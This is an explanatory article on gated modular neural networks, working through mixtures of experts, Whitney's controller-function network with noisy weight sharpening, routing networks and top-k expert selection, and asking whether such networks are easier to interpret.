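# Modular neural networks that select functions with a gate, and whether they are easier to interpret

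## What modules, gates and entangled units are

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Each layer of the network multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, sums the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definitions. A neuron is one output coordinate of a layer, its activation is the value it takes for a given input, and *d* neurons together span a *d*-dimensional activation space. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly measures the error on example inputs and shifts every weight slightly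 in the direction that reduces the error.

In an ordinary network every weight takes part in processing every input. A modular network divides its weights among modules. A module is a part of the network that has its own weights, computes a function, and can contribute to a given input or stay out of it. A gate is the part that sets how much each module contributes. Some papers call the gate a router or a controller. For an input *x*, with gate weights *g* and modules *f*, the output is

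output(*x*) = *g*₁(*x*)·*f*₁(*x*) + *g*₂(*x*)·*f*₂(*x*) + … + *g*ₙ(*x*)·*f*ₙ(*x*)

The gate weights are usually positive and sum to 1. Suppose the gate gives two modules the weights 0.7 and 0.3. Under soft selection, both modules run, and the output is 0.7 times the first result plus 0.3 times the second. Under hard selection, only one module runs. This saves computation and makes it clear which module produced the answer, but it is harder to train because jumping from one module to another gives gradient descent no smooth slope to follow. Top-k routing is a compromise that uses only the few modules with the highest weights.

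Units are entangled when each takes part in several computations, so that nobody can change or study one alone. A "unit" here can be a neuron, a whole module or a direction in activation space. Researchers hope that the gate in a modular network will disentangle the computation, so that people can understand the network one module at a time.

### The mixture of experts

The best-known early design of this kind is from *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), in which Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues described a system of small "expert" networks and a gating network. They wanted to reduce interference, which occurs when a single network learns several subtasks and the weight changes that help with one disturb the others. Interference slows learning and hurts performance on new cases. If a gate sends each case to one or a few experts, training on that case changes the weights of those experts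 and not the others.

Earlier systems had not achieved this separation, and the reason lay in how they measured error. They compared the desired output *d* with the blend of all the experts' outputs *o*, weighted by the gate's proportions *p*:

*E* = ‖*d* − Σ *p*ᵢ*o*ᵢ‖²

If the desired output is 10 and the gate gives two experts a weight of 0.5 each, outputs of 16 and 4 blend to 10. The error is zero because the experts' mistakes cancel, although neither expert has solved the case. Changing one expert alters the correction the other needs, so the experts stay coupled throughout training, and many of them end up contributing to every case.

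Jacobs and colleagues changed the error. They treated the gate's proportions as the probabilities of picking a single expert, and took the expected error of that pick:

*E* = Σ *p*ᵢ‖*d* − *o*ᵢ‖²

In the same example the error is now 0.5 × 36 + 0.5 × 36 = 36, and gradient descent moves each expert towards 10 whatever the other one outputs. It also raises the gate's weight for any expert whose error is below the weighted average. If the outputs reach 12 and 4, the errors are 4 and 36 and their average is 20, so the gate shifts towards the expert that outputs 12. Over many steps the system tends to devote one expert to each case. In their simulations, Jacobs and colleagues used another variant that scales each expert's correction by how well it fits the case compared with the others, so the best-fitting expert adapts fastest.

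"Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" tested its method on four vowels spoken by 75 people, with each utterance reduced to two resonance frequencies. The vowels form two pairs that are easy to confuse, and each expert could draw only one straight dividing line. Mixtures of four or eight experts reached the same 90 percent accuracy on new speakers as ordinary networks of similar size, in about half as many passes through the data. In the run described in most detail, one expert separated the first pair of vowels, and two experts shared the second pair because the best boundary there is slightly curved. The remaining experts had gate weights of practically zero for every case. All runs ended with only two or three experts in use.

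So a gate can learn to select, but it won't necessarily use one module for each task that a person would list. Whitney (2016), in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, a master's thesis at MIT, judged that the competitive version produced well-separated functions but was much harder to train than the blend. Whitney's controller-function network tried to combine well-separated functions with easier training.

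### Disentangled data and disentangled computation

Whitney applies the word "disentangled" to both data and computation. A representation of data is disentangled if an ordinary change in the world changes only a few of its numbers. Whitney's example is a video of a room in which someone flips the light switch. Only one number changes if the representation has a number for "lights on", whereas every pixel changes if the representation is the raw image.

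Whitney trained a network to compress each picture of a face into 200 numbers and redraw the picture from them. One number was meant to represent the horizontal angle of the face, one its tilt, one the direction of the light, and the other 197 everything else, such as identity and expression. In each small batch of training pictures, only one of these properties varied. Before redrawing, the program replaced every number except the chosen one with its average over the batch, so the chosen number had to account for all the variation. The resulting representation was disentangled, meaning that it stored pose and lighting separately, so Whitney could change the light number alone and get the same face in the same pose under different lighting.

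Disentangled computation concerns the procedure instead. Whitney's example of one extreme is the image classifier that Krizhevsky and colleagues built in 2012, which uses 60 million weights to map a picture to probabilities over 1,000 labels. It runs the same matrix multiplications on every picture, and its only visible division is into layers. At the other extreme is a 370-byte Python program for FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that prints "fizz" for multiples of three and "buzz" for multiples of five. The program consists of small functions, one of which only tests divisibility by three. A reader can understand that function on its own, and a programmer can reuse it elsewhere.

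Whitney calls the comparison unfair because FizzBuzz is trivial, while no one knows how to write an image classifier as a short program. The comparison still shows what a modular network is supposed to borrow from ordinary software. Whitney imagines a classifier with one module that tells indoor from outdoor scenes and a separate classifier for each. The indoor classifier would be easier to check, because anyone would notice something wrong if it predicted a train.

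Disentanglement and interpretability are different properties. Whitney lists both among five virtues of a representation, along with good performance at its task, reusability and compactness. An interpretable representation is one that people find easy to understand. Whitney's practical test is whether a person can predict how a change in the representation changes the thing represented, and the reverse. For pictures and sounds, disentanglement and interpretability usually go together, because people already think of scenes in terms of separate objects, positions and lights.

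The most disentangled representation is not always the easiest to interpret in domains where human intuition is weak. Whitney asks the reader to imagine the best possible model of stock prices. One of its latents (the entries of its internal representation) might combine public opinion in the news, consumer confidence and the chance that the Federal Reserve will raise interest rates. This mixture might be the most independent factor behind prices, and so the most disentangled choice, because disentanglement in this sense depends on the structure of the data. A person would still find three latents, one for each ingredient, easier to read, because interpretability depends on the person reading.

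### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A module may be hard to interpret even if it handles only one kind of input. Researchers describe a network in terms of features, which are properties of the input such as "contains a curve" or "is written in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction in activation space, and the activations move further along that direction when the feature is stronger. If every feature lined up with its own neuron, a person could interpret the network one neuron at a time. Neurons that respond to only one feature are called monosemantic.

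Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and reports finding one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

One cause of entangled units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues analyse the smallest case, two features and one hidden neuron. Suppose the neuron's value is the first feature minus the second. A positive value is read back as the first feature, and the size of a negative value as the second, with the other feature set to zero. The inputs (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.5) give 0.8 and −0.5, and both are read back correctly. When both features are present, as in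 (0.8, 0.5), the value is 0.3, which is wrongly read back as (0.3, 0).

The scheme works well when features are sparse, meaning rarely present. If two features each occur independently in 1 percent of inputs, they occur together in only one input in 10,000. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks stored only the most important features, one per dimension, when features were common, and stored more when features were rare. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a decoder with a ReLU recovers two such features almost perfectly as they become rarer, while any purely linear decoder misses at least half of the variation in each.

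However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Two features can have directions that do not overlap but run diagonally between two neurons, and then both neurons respond to both features. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by overlapping directions, without reference to neurons.

Elhage and colleagues expected mixture-of-experts models to have less superposition. They argued that superposition exploits the rarity of features, and that a mixture of experts exploits the same rarity in another way, by using its gate to leave most neurons switched off for most inputs. For example, neurons for German need not run on French text.

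Bricken and colleagues later found a limit to this hope. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. This result depends on the cross-entropy loss used to train language models, and Bricken and colleagues note that squared error need not favour the mixture. A gate that switches on one module at a time faces a similar pressure to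 use one module for several things whenever it has fewer modules than there are things to tell apart.

The main tool for interpreting polysemantic layers is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained on the activations of a finished model. It approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, whose entries are called latents. Its training penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many latents at once. Bricken and colleagues extracted dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents from a layer of 512 neurons. They studied a dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail and judged its latents easier to interpret than the neurons. However, Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. They also warn that a network may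 not use a feature that people can describe well.

### Three claims to test separately

A modular network is easier to understand only if several conditions hold, and people often treat evidence for one of them as evidence for all.

The weakest claim is that the gate is selective, meaning that it puts nearly all its weight on one or a few modules and sends different inputs to different ones. Reading the gate weights is enough to check this. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton found in a larger vowel experiment that the trained gate nearly always gave one expert a weight near 1. But we can know that a gate is selective without knowing what the inputs it sends to a module have in common. *RouterInterp* (2026) argues that the routing decision may be polysemantic even if each expert represents its assigned features monosemantically.

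A stronger claim is that each module computes one thing. To check this, researchers ablate a module, by removing it or setting its output to zero, and see which abilities get worse. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) use a standard from neuroscience called double dissociation, in which removing part A harms task A but not task B, and removing part B does the reverse. Selective responses are only a proxy for this, since a part can respond mostly to one task and still be needed for another.

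The most important claim for interpretability is that a person can say what the module does and predict its behaviour from that description. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of over 300 works, argues that an interpretation is a hypothesis, useful only so far as its predictions come true, and only on the kind of data where someone has checked them. Whitney's stock-price latent could satisfy both of the other claims and fail this one. Nowlan and Hinton's vowel experiment is a milder case. When their gate received the speaker's identity, the experts divided the 75 speakers roughly into men, women and children, and in a typical run one expert took 27 of the 32 men. "Men's voices" is a natural name for that expert, but it also took five women, so the name is wrong for ten speakers, those five women and the five men who went to other experts.

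## The controller-function network

The controller-function network, which Whitney built in 2016, is a mixture of experts whose gate has a memory. During training, the gate gradually moves from blending modules to picking one. Whitney wanted the network to train as easily as the blended mixture of 1991 but end up with separate experts, as the competitive mixture does. The network is small enough to work through by hand, and later researchers have tested several of the assumptions behind it.

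### From input to output

Whitney calls the gate a controller and the modules functions. The controller is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a kind of network that handles a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Each function is a single layer followed by a PReLU, a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative numbers by a learned slope instead of replacing them with zero. For each input, the network does the following:

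1. The controller reads the input and outputs one weight *C* for each function. The weights sum to 1.
2. Every function processes the input, all in parallel.
3. The network multiplies each function's output *f* by its weight.
4. The sum of the weighted outputs is the network's answer *y*.

Every function runs on every input, even when its weight is zero, so the design saves no computation. Whitney also proposed feeding the output back in for several rounds so that the controller could chain simple functions into longer procedures, but left this for future work.

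### Why an unused function stays as it is

The weights *C* also control how much each function learns. Let *E* be the error on one input and θᵢ the adjustable numbers inside function *i*. Those numbers affect the answer only through the term *C*ᵢ·*f*ᵢ, so the chain rule gives

∂*E*/∂θᵢ = *C*ᵢ(*x*) · ∂*E*/∂*y* · ∂*f*ᵢ/∂θᵢ

The factor ∂*E*/∂*y* is the same for all functions. If the controller gives two functions weights of 0.98 and 0.02, and their outputs are equally sensitive to their own parameters, the first changes 49 times as much as the second. A function with a weight near zero hardly changes, so training on one task barely affects the functions used for other tasks. The controller can protect a function on one input and use it on the next. An ordinary network can protect a neuron only by learning connections close to zero, which takes many examples and removes the neuron from the computation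 for every input.

The gradient for the controller is simpler, because ∂*y*/∂*C*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*x*) depends on the function's output and not on its slope. Whitney points out that the functions could therefore be ordinary handwritten programs, which have no slope. A person could read such modules from the start, though the thesis contains no experiment with them.

### Why blending leaves functions entangled

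Soft selection makes early training easier for gradient descent. The functions are all close to random at that stage, so there is no good basis for selecting only one, and blending them lets every function improve a little on every input. Whitney found that networks with soft selection learned quickly and ended up blending all their functions.

The error gives training no reason to undo the blend. Suppose that for some input, task A calls for the answer 10 and task B for the answer 2. Two modules could output 10 and 2, with the gate picking one of them. But they could also output 14 and −2, with gate weights of 0.75 and 0.25 for task A and the reverse for task B:

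- Task A: 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × (−2) = 10
- Task B: 0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × (−2) = 2

A gated network can get two tasks, A and B, right even though neither of its modules computes either task. Suppose the gate weights the two modules 0.75 and 0.25 for task A, and 0.25 and 0.75 for task B. If the modules are linear, the first can compute 1.5A − 0.5B and the second 1.5B − 0.5A, and the weighted sums are correct on every input. Such mixtures exist for almost any gate weights, so the solution with one task per module is one of infinitely many that fit equally well. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) calls this the identification problem and cites it as a reason why mixtures of experts often spread one task over many experts.

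### Sharpening with noise

Whitney used a continuation method, which starts with an easy version of a problem and gradually turns it into the hard one. Training starts with soft selection, which is the easy version, and moves toward hard selection. A number γ (gamma) sets how far training has moved between the two.

The main ingredient, weight sharpening, comes from *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), in which Graves, Wayne and Danihelka connected a network to an external memory. They let each read or write touch all memory locations to some degree, so that gradient descent could train the system, and added a focusing mechanism that concentrates on a few locations. Sharpening raises each weight to the power γ and divides by the total:

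*w*′ᵢ = *w*ᵢ^γ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ^γ

At γ = 1, the weights stay the same. At γ = 2, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31, and higher values of γ widen the gap further.

Sharpening alone would not force the controller to choose one function, because the controller can learn to cancel it at any γ. Suppose the best blend for the current functions is 0.7 and 0.3. At γ = 100, the controller can output weights of about 0.502 and 0.498, which are proportional to the hundredth roots of 0.7 and 0.3, and sharpening turns them back into 0.7 and 0.3.

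Whitney therefore adds a small random number to each weight before raising it to the power. In the thesis example the controller aims for an even split, and noise turns 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.49 and 0.51. At γ = 100 this becomes

0.49¹⁰⁰ / (0.49¹⁰⁰ + 0.51¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.018 and 0.51¹⁰⁰ / (0.49¹⁰⁰ + 0.51¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.982

(The general formula in the thesis leaves the noise out of the denominator, but the weights sum to 1 only if the noise is in both the numerator and the denominator, as in the example.) The same noise at γ = 10 would give weights of 0.40 and 0.60, so its effect increases with γ. Noise also prevents the controller from using hundredth roots to set intermediate weights. If it shifts 0.502 and 0.498 to 0.492 and 0.508, the intended weights of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.04 and 0.96. Noise matters little when the controller strongly favors one function. If 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.89 and 0.11, the first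 function still gets practically all the weight.

A controller that keeps blending therefore makes a near-random pick, and its error rises. In the earlier example, experts that output 16 and 4 blended evenly to the right answer, 10. With weights of 0.018 and 0.982, their combined answer is about 4.2. The experts' errors no longer reliably cancel. Jacobs and colleagues also prevented this cancelling in 1991, but Whitney's method adds the pressure against blending slowly, after the functions have had time to become useful.

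γ has to increase slowly because high values make the controller's choices hard to change. For two functions, the derivative of the sharpened weight *w*′₁ with respect to log(*w*₁/*w*₂) is γ·*w*′₁·*w*′₂. This is 0.25 for even weights at γ = 1, but below 10⁻¹⁵ for weights of 0.6 and 0.4 at γ = 100, which is too small for gradient descent to reverse a bad choice.

High powers can also make the sharpening formula fail. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) warns that the formula can turn every weight into zero and then divide by zero. For example, at γ = 100, eight equal weights of 0.125 each become about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Dividing all the weights by the largest one before raising them to the power avoids the problem without changing the result.

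The method also worked outside the controller-function network. Whitney, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Visual Concepts with Continuation Learning*, applied it to pairs of consecutive video frames. Their network encoded each frame as a long list of numbers, and a gate picked one number to take from the new frame and kept the rest from the old one. The network had to redraw the new frame from this mixed list, so the picked number had to carry whatever had changed. They raised γ in proportion to the number of passes through the data, and the gate's choices were fully binary by the end. In the video game Breakout, where the gate could pick three numbers, one came to control the paddle's position and another the number of lives left.

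In the thesis, Whitney compared training with both noise and sharpening to training with neither, so the claim that the controller would cancel sharpening without noise rests on the argument above, not on an experiment. Noise by itself may do little. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks without a gate on four independent functions. Adding noise of constant size to the neurons left the functions mixed together, while noise that grew with a neuron's activity separated them. They show that, for a network's final layer, constant noise amounts to a penalty on large weights, and this penalty is no greater for a mixed solution than for a separate one. Whitney's noise also has a constant size, but sharpening then raises the noisy values to a power, which magnifies small differences.

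### The experiment with eight functions

Whitney tested the network on eight simple operations, using random lists of ten numbers between 0 and 1 as inputs. The table shows the result of each operation on a shorter list, 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8.

| Function | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| rotate | moves every number one place right and the last to the front | 8 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 |
| add-a-b | adds the second half to the first half | 6 8 10 12 5 6 7 8 |
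| rot-a | rotates the first half only | 4 1 2 3 5 6 7 8 |
| switch | swaps the two halves | 5 6 7 8 1 2 3 4 |
| zero | sets everything to zero | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| zero-a | sets the first half to zero | 0 0 0 0 5 6 7 8 |
| add-one | adds 1 to every number | 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 |
| swap-first | swaps the first two numbers | 2 1 3 4 5 6 7 8 |

A random list doesn't show which operation to apply, so without further information the best possible answer would be the average of all eight results. Whitney therefore supplied a task index, a row of eight digits with a 1 in the position of the wanted operation and 0 elsewhere. In the controller-function network, only the controller received this index.

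The measure of disentanglement is the L2 norm of the controller's weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares:

score = √(*C*₁² + *C*₂² + … + *C*₈²)

The weights lie between 0 and 1, so no square is larger than the weight itself, and the squares sum to at most 1. They reach 1 only if one function has all the weight. The average weight is 1/8, and the average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the squares sum to at least 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8. The score is therefore at least 1/√8 ≈ 0.35, its value when all eight functions have equal weight. The scale is uneven, since an even blend of two functions already scores 0.71, a little past the midpoint of the range.

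With noise and sharpening, the score rose quickly during training and the controller ended with fully binary choices. Whitney reports that each operation was handled by its own function, with no loss of accuracy. The same network without noise and sharpening also produced correct outputs but stayed highly entangled.

A score of 1 shows only that the gate is selective, since a gate that sent all eight tasks to one module would also score 1. In this experiment, though, a high score with a low error does imply separate functions for the eight tasks. Each function receives only the list of numbers, so it produces the same output for the same list whatever the task is, and therefore cannot perform two of the operations. This inference does not hold for modules whose input identifies the task.

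The experiment was easy in other ways too. Each operation only moves, adds or erases numbers, so a single layer can compute it exactly, and there were as many function layers as operations. The controller only had to match eight labels to eight functions, which a lookup table could do, so the task didn't require the LSTM's memory. Whitney argues that splitting a computation into modules would greatly improve its interpretability, but did not measure whether people understood the network better. Nobody had to work out what a function did or predict its output, and Whitney knew the eight operations in advance.

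### The forgetting test

Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on one task destroys the ability to do another. Whitney trained a controller-function network and an ordinary feedforward network on all eight operations until both had learned them. Whitney then continued training both on one operation alone, with the same learning rate, and tracked their average error on the other seven.

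The feedforward network's error on the other operations kept rising, while the controller-function network showed almost no forgetting. The controller-function network was also much smaller, with 2,176 parameters compared with 13,013, and Whitney notes that smaller feedforward networks forget even more. Each of the eight functions is a layer that takes ten numbers and outputs ten, with 100 weights, ten offsets and one PReLU slope, so together they account for 888 of the 2,176 parameters. The controller has the other 1,288.

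Whitney attributes the result to the gradient rule, since the controller gave near-zero weights to the seven unused functions, so they hardly changed. But the rule does not protect the controller, which every task shares, so retraining could have damaged it. The controller was probably not damaged because its choices were already binary, which makes the slope of a sharpened gate close to zero. The network had also learned all eight operations together before the test, so it never had to learn a new task while keeping old ones.

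When later researchers trained gated networks on tasks one after another, forgetting returned. In *MoB*, Vyas (2025) split images of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. A network with four experts and a learned gate ended at 19.5 percent accuracy and ordinary training at 19.8 percent, about what a system would score if it remembered only the last task. Sending batches of images to experts at random reached 46 percent. Vyas attributes the gated network's result to the gate forgetting which expert handles which digits, and replaced the gate with an auction that sends each batch to the expert with the lowest combined error and forgetting. The auction reached 89 percent, but its bids depend on the correct answer, so the bidding formula cannot choose an expert for an unlabeled image.

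When a model gets worse at earlier tasks, it isn't clear from accuracy alone whether the gate or the experts are responsible. In *SAME*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in a model that takes images and text. They attached small trainable experts to it, trained it on eight tasks in turn and saved a copy after each. With every new task, the gate sent more inputs from the first task to different experts. The researchers then froze the experts in each copy and retrained only the gate on the first task. This would have restored the original accuracy if only the gate had changed, but it didn't, and the loss grew with later tasks, so the experts had changed as well.

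The gradient rule protects an expert only if the gate sends new tasks to other experts, which depends on how clearly the gate can tell tasks apart. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, trained mixture-of-experts language models on eight tasks in sequence. The smaller model lost an average of 11.2 points on earlier tasks, although its gate used few experts at a time and spread the work evenly. They found that the gate's input mixes several kinds of information, including the subject of a text, the position of a word and how common it is. Words with different combinations of these properties went to the same expert, and experts that received more varied inputs forgot more. Dividing the gate's input into parts and routing each part separately reduced the drop to 4.5 points in the smaller model, but only from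 5.5 to 5.1 points in a larger one. Whitney's controller avoided this problem because it received the task as a separate, unambiguous code.

### Learning without the task index

Other researchers removed the restrictions of the 2016 experiment one at a time. In *Modular Networks* (2018), each modular layer has its own controller, which picks a few modules based on that layer's input. These layers can be placed anywhere in a larger network, so the computation does not have to fit into a single layer.

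Sandbrink and colleagues removed the task index and the controller. Their network computes the same weighted sum, with a plain matrix as each module, but gradient descent adjusts the gate weights directly, together with the modules. The tasks alternate in long blocks, and the network receives no signal about which task is active or when it changes.

Sandbrink and colleagues' two-task network began in what they call the forgetful regime, in which both modules adapted to whichever task was active and overwrote what they had learned before. After several blocks, each module specialized in one task. From then on, only the gate weights had to change when the task switched, and the network adapted much faster. The network reached this flexible regime only when the gate weights changed faster than the modules and penalties kept the gate weights positive and limited their total. A comparison network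 without these constraints stayed forgetful.

In Whitney's design, the gradients for the modules and the gate make specialisation reinforce itself. A low gate weight shrinks a module's updates on the current task, so the module keeps what it has learned. A module that already does its task well gives the gate a stronger gradient, because that gradient depends on the module's output. The mathematical analysis covers linear networks, and the nonlinear test was small, with two digit-classification tasks.

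Giving the gate the index does not guarantee that the modules specialize either. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 models on artificial tasks with 2 to 32 rules. In one design, as in Whitney's, the gate received only the index of the rule. Some modules still went unused while others handled several rules, and the problem grew with the number of rules. Mittal and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent without a sharpening schedule, and they also gave the index to the modules, so a single module could learn several rules.

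## Other ways to train the choice of module

Whitney's network runs every function on every input. Other researchers trained networks to select modules and run only those from the first training step, so that a network can hold many more modules without doing more computation per input. This requires training a discrete choice directly.

### Why a discrete choice is hard to train

Gradient descent can't directly train a gate to choose one module over another, because small changes to the gate's scores usually leave the output unchanged. Suppose a gate gives two modules the scores 2.0 and 1.9 and runs the one with the higher score. Raising the second score to 1.95 has no effect on the output, while raising it to 2.01 switches to the second module. The error from running the first module also contains no information about what the second would have produced, because that module never ran.

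The modules also all start out random, so the gate has no good basis for choosing among them, and the modules cannot specialise while the gate keeps sending them a changing mix of inputs. Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues (2019) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation*. Some of their networks never got past this stage and performed no better than chance.

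If training does get going, one module's small early lead over the others tends to grow. Rosenbaum and colleagues illustrate this with points scattered along two different lines and three modules that can each fit one line. The ideal solution uses one module per line. But if one module happens to start closer to the data than the others, the gate sends it all the points. That module improves with training while the others stay as bad as they were, so switching to them becomes less and less worthwhile. The network ends up with one line that fits neither group well. Each of the methods below needs some way to prevent this failure, called collapse.

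### Treating the choice as a hidden variable

In *Modular Networks*, Kirsch, Kunze and Barber treated the selection as a latent variable, which in statistics means a quantity that affects the data but that nobody recorded. For an input *x*, the gate gives each possible selection *a* of *K* modules out of *M* a probability *p*(*a*|*x*). The network built from those modules then gives the correct answer *y* a probability *p*(*y*|*x*, *a*). Training should maximise the total probability of the correct answers, summed over the training examples:

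Σ log *p*(*y*|*x*), where *p*(*y*|*x*) = Σₐ *p*(*y*|*x*, *a*) · *p*(*a*|*x*)

The inner sum covers every possible selection. Their image classifier picked 2 of 10 modules in each of five layers, which makes 10¹⁰ terms for every image. They avoided the sum by storing a single current selection for each training example, random at first, and alternating between two steps:

1. The gate proposes a few new selections for a small batch of examples (ten each in the language experiment). The program scores each proposal and the stored selection by *p*(*y*|*x*, *a*) · *p*(*a*|*x*), and stores the best one.
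2. The stored selections stay fixed for several gradient steps (15 in the language experiment). These steps train the selected modules to give the correct answer and the gate to predict the stored selection.

This is a version of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for problems with hidden variables. The choice of module stays fixed while the weights change, so no gradient has to pass through it.

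Suppose the stored selection for an example is module A, which gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2, and the gate gives A a probability of 0.5. A's score is the product, 0.10. Module B has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, so it scores 0.18 and replaces A. Module C gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, but the gate gives C only 0.05, so C scores 0.045 and does not replace B. Including the gate's probability in the score helps assign similar inputs to the same module, since a smooth gate gives similar inputs similar probabilities.

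The three researchers first tried the method on an artificial problem with two clusters of points, one to be rotated and the other rescaled. The two modules divided the clusters perfectly, one each. They then trained small language models on Penn Treebank, a collection of 0.9 million words, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, so lower is better. Picking one of 15 modules for each word gave a perplexity of 229.7, compared with 247.4 for a network with one fixed module and 241.3 for one that ran three fixed modules on every word. Training the same choice by reinforcement learning gave 240.8, and noisy top-k selection, an early form of the method now common in language models, gave 422.6. Picking three of 15 modules gave 246.5, which was worse than picking one. Each module had only eight neurons, so the ranking may not hold for large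 models.

A few of the 15 modules had recognisable roles, such as handling numerals, the beginnings of sentences or the word "the". On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the modular network fitted its training pictures better than an ordinary network but was no more accurate on new ones. The researchers found that the gate had overfitted, or learned details specific to the training pictures. A more constrained gate reduced the overfitting.

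The method prevents collapse without a term that rewards variety, but only if it takes enough gradient steps between reassignments. It also needs extra computation, because the program must run the network once for each proposed selection.

### Learning the choice from rewards

Rosenbaum, Klinger and Riemer (2017), in *Routing Networks*, trained the gate by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and makes those that earn high rewards more likely. Their gate, which they call a router, picks a module to apply to the input, then picks another to apply to the result, and so on up to a fixed number of steps. In the main experiment, it picked three times, each time from 20 modules, so there were 8,000 possible paths.

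After each training image, the modules on the chosen path learn by ordinary gradient descent. The gate needs no gradient because it learns from a reward, which is +1 if the network's answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. The training program compares this reward with the running average for the same choice and raises or lowers that choice's probability accordingly. The size of the change also depends on how probable the choice already was, which dampens swings while the modules are still changing.

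Rosenbaum and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes of pictures fall into 20 groups of five. Each group was a task, and the network had to pick the right class within the group. In the best version, each task had its own gate, a table of probabilities with a row for each step and a column for each module. The task label selected the table, so the picture did not affect the path. This version reached 60 percent accuracy and took 5.6 hours to train. Cross-stitch networks, which blend the outputs of all modules with learned weights, reached 53 percent and took about 38 hours.

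A single gate for all tasks reached only 44 percent. In the cases the researchers inspected, it often sent every task to the same one or two modules at each step. Separate gates avoided this, but tasks still shared some modules. On ten digit-recognition tasks, where the gates also earned a reward for picking modules already in frequent use, they settled on seven modules at the first step, four at the second and five at the third.

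The 2019 follow-up removed the task labels. With a single gate that chose modules based on the network's activations, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was no better than chance. On a language task with three possible answers, accuracy was zero because the network kept choosing a fourth answer that existed only for technical reasons. Giving each layer its own gate helped two of the learning algorithms, but their accuracy stayed about 30 percent below that of networks with labels.

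Rosenbaum and colleagues also tried the Gumbel method, which replaces the random choice with a differentiable approximation. Its gradient estimates vary less than those of basic reinforcement learning but are biased. In their experiments, it performed much like the weaker reinforcement-learning algorithms.

They trace both collapse and overfitting to how finely the gate can divide the inputs. Collapse occurs when the gate cannot tell inputs apart and sends them all the same way, while a gate that can treat every input separately can overfit by fitting noise. In one of their illustrations, three modules multiply a number by 3, by 0.1 and by 0.8, and the gate may apply three modules in a row. The products give ten different slopes, from 0.001 to 27. If the data are noisy points along a single line, the gate can give each point whichever slope comes closest, and will then do badly on new points.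 Choosing by task label prevents this, because all inputs from one task take the same path. The problem persists in large models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixtures of experts overfit more to repeated data.

### Top-k selection in language models

Current language models use a simpler method. They process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a list of numbers called its hidden state. A transformer, the standard design, alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a gate that picks *k* of them for each token.

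*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced this kind of layer before transformers became standard. Its model with 4,096 experts, four of them active at a time, had 24 percent lower perplexity than ordinary models that did the same amount of computation.

The gate multiplies the hidden state *h* by a matrix *P*, which has one row per expert, to get one score per expert. These scores are called logits. Suppose there are four experts, *k* is 2, the hidden state is (1, 2), and the rows of *P* are (1, 0.5), (−1, 1), (0.5, 0) and (0.5, −0.5):

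1. The logits are 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5.
2. The two highest belong to experts 1 and 2, so only those experts run.
3. The softmax function turns their logits into positive weights that sum to 1: *e*² / (*e*² + *e*¹) ≈ 0.73 and *e*¹ / (*e*² + *e*¹) ≈ 0.27.
4. If expert 1 outputs (4, 0) and expert 2 outputs (0, 8), the layer's output is 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 8) ≈ (2.9, 2.2), which the model adds to the hidden state.

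Some models apply softmax to all four logits before selecting. The weights are then 0.60 and 0.22, which do not sum to 1.

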